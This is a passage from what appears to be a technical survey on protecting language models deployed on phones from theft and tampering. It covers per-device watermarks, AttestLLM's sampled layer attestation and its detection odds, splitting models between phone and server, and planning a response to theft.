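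The tests of THEMIS used image models, so they don't show how well this method would work on a language model. If every phone has the same watermark, the provider also can't use it to tell which phone a model leaked from. The provider could put a different watermark in each copy, but then it could no longer send everyone the same encrypted file. Marking only a small adapter for each phone would keep the downloads manageable, but a thief with two phones could compare their adapters to look for the marks.

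### Checking which model a phone runs

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses watermarks that are meant to let a hardware vendor stop resellers and others from replacing the approved model on its devices. The model runs in the normal world and carries a signature in the intermediate results of every layer. After every 100 tokens, a protected virtual machine picks a few layers at random, runs stored test data through them and checks for the signature. If any part of the signature is missing, the device blocks the model.

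The check added 8.3% to the time per token for 8-bit models and 9.3% for 4-bit models. Running the whole model in the TEE in small pieces added several hundred percent. The watermark barely affected the models' quality.

Checking only a sample of layers means that a change can escape for a while. If an attacker alters *t* of a model's *M* layers and each check examines *k*, the chance of escaping *r* checks is

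$$P = \left(\frac{\binom{M-t}{k}}{\binom{M}{k}}\right)^r$$

If each check examines four of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, an attacker who altered four layers would have about a 0.7% chance of escaping detection over ten checks (1,000 tokens). An attacker who altered only one layer would have about a 31% chance, which would fall below 1% after 4,000 tokens.

AttestLLM leaves the weights in ordinary memory and does not keep them secret. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system can be trusted, while TZ-LLM assumes the opposite. The hypervisor relies on the operating system's reports to confirm that the approved model is running. An attacker who controlled the kernel could copy the weights, and might also submit the approved model for checking while running another.

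The system can help a phone maker keep stolen or altered models off its own devices, but it can't stop a thief from running a copy on a laptop that makes no such check. A provider worried about theft would therefore need both the system and memory protection. Locking phones in this way also prevents owners from choosing their own models, which some customers will not accept.

### Giving the thief less to steal

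The most dependable way to limit the loss is to put less on the phone. A provider can ship a small model that handles common tasks and keep its best model on a server. A thief then gets only the small model, which competitors could more easily reproduce. The user loses some quality offline, so the provider has to decide which tasks must work without a connection.

Another option is to keep some of the model's layers on a server. HybridTEE, an image-model system in the *SoK* survey, divides a model between TrustZone on the phone and an Intel TEE on a server. With a language model, each token would require a network round trip. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the phone can generate at most 20 tokens per second, even if the computation takes no time.

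Long prompts would be slower still. If each layer passes on 4,096 numbers per token, at 16 bits each, the phone agent T3A's 11,400-token prompt would produce about 93 MB to upload, which would take over seven seconds at 100 megabits per second. The upload would not be private either, since Alhalawani and colleagues showed that a model's internal state can reveal the meaning of a prompt. A TEE on the server would reduce that risk, but it would be exposed to the attacks on server TEEs described above.

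Dividing the work between the phone and the server by task usually makes more sense. A phone could read the screen and tap buttons locally, and use the server only for difficult planning. Agent code can be divided the same way. A bank should enforce transfer limits on its own server, where a stolen copy of the agent can't change them, and issue each phone its own short-lived access key instead of a shared key.

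The provider should also write a plan in advance for responding to a theft. The plan should name who can stop the key server from releasing the current model and who holds the watermark's triggers, and state how quickly the provider can replace each asset. A new system prompt or access key may take hours, while retraining a model may take months. If the provider can replace a secret quickly, it can accept a weaker defence for it. If weights would take months to replace and a competitor would pay a laboratory to extract them, the provider would do better to keep them on a server until phones offer tested memory encryption.
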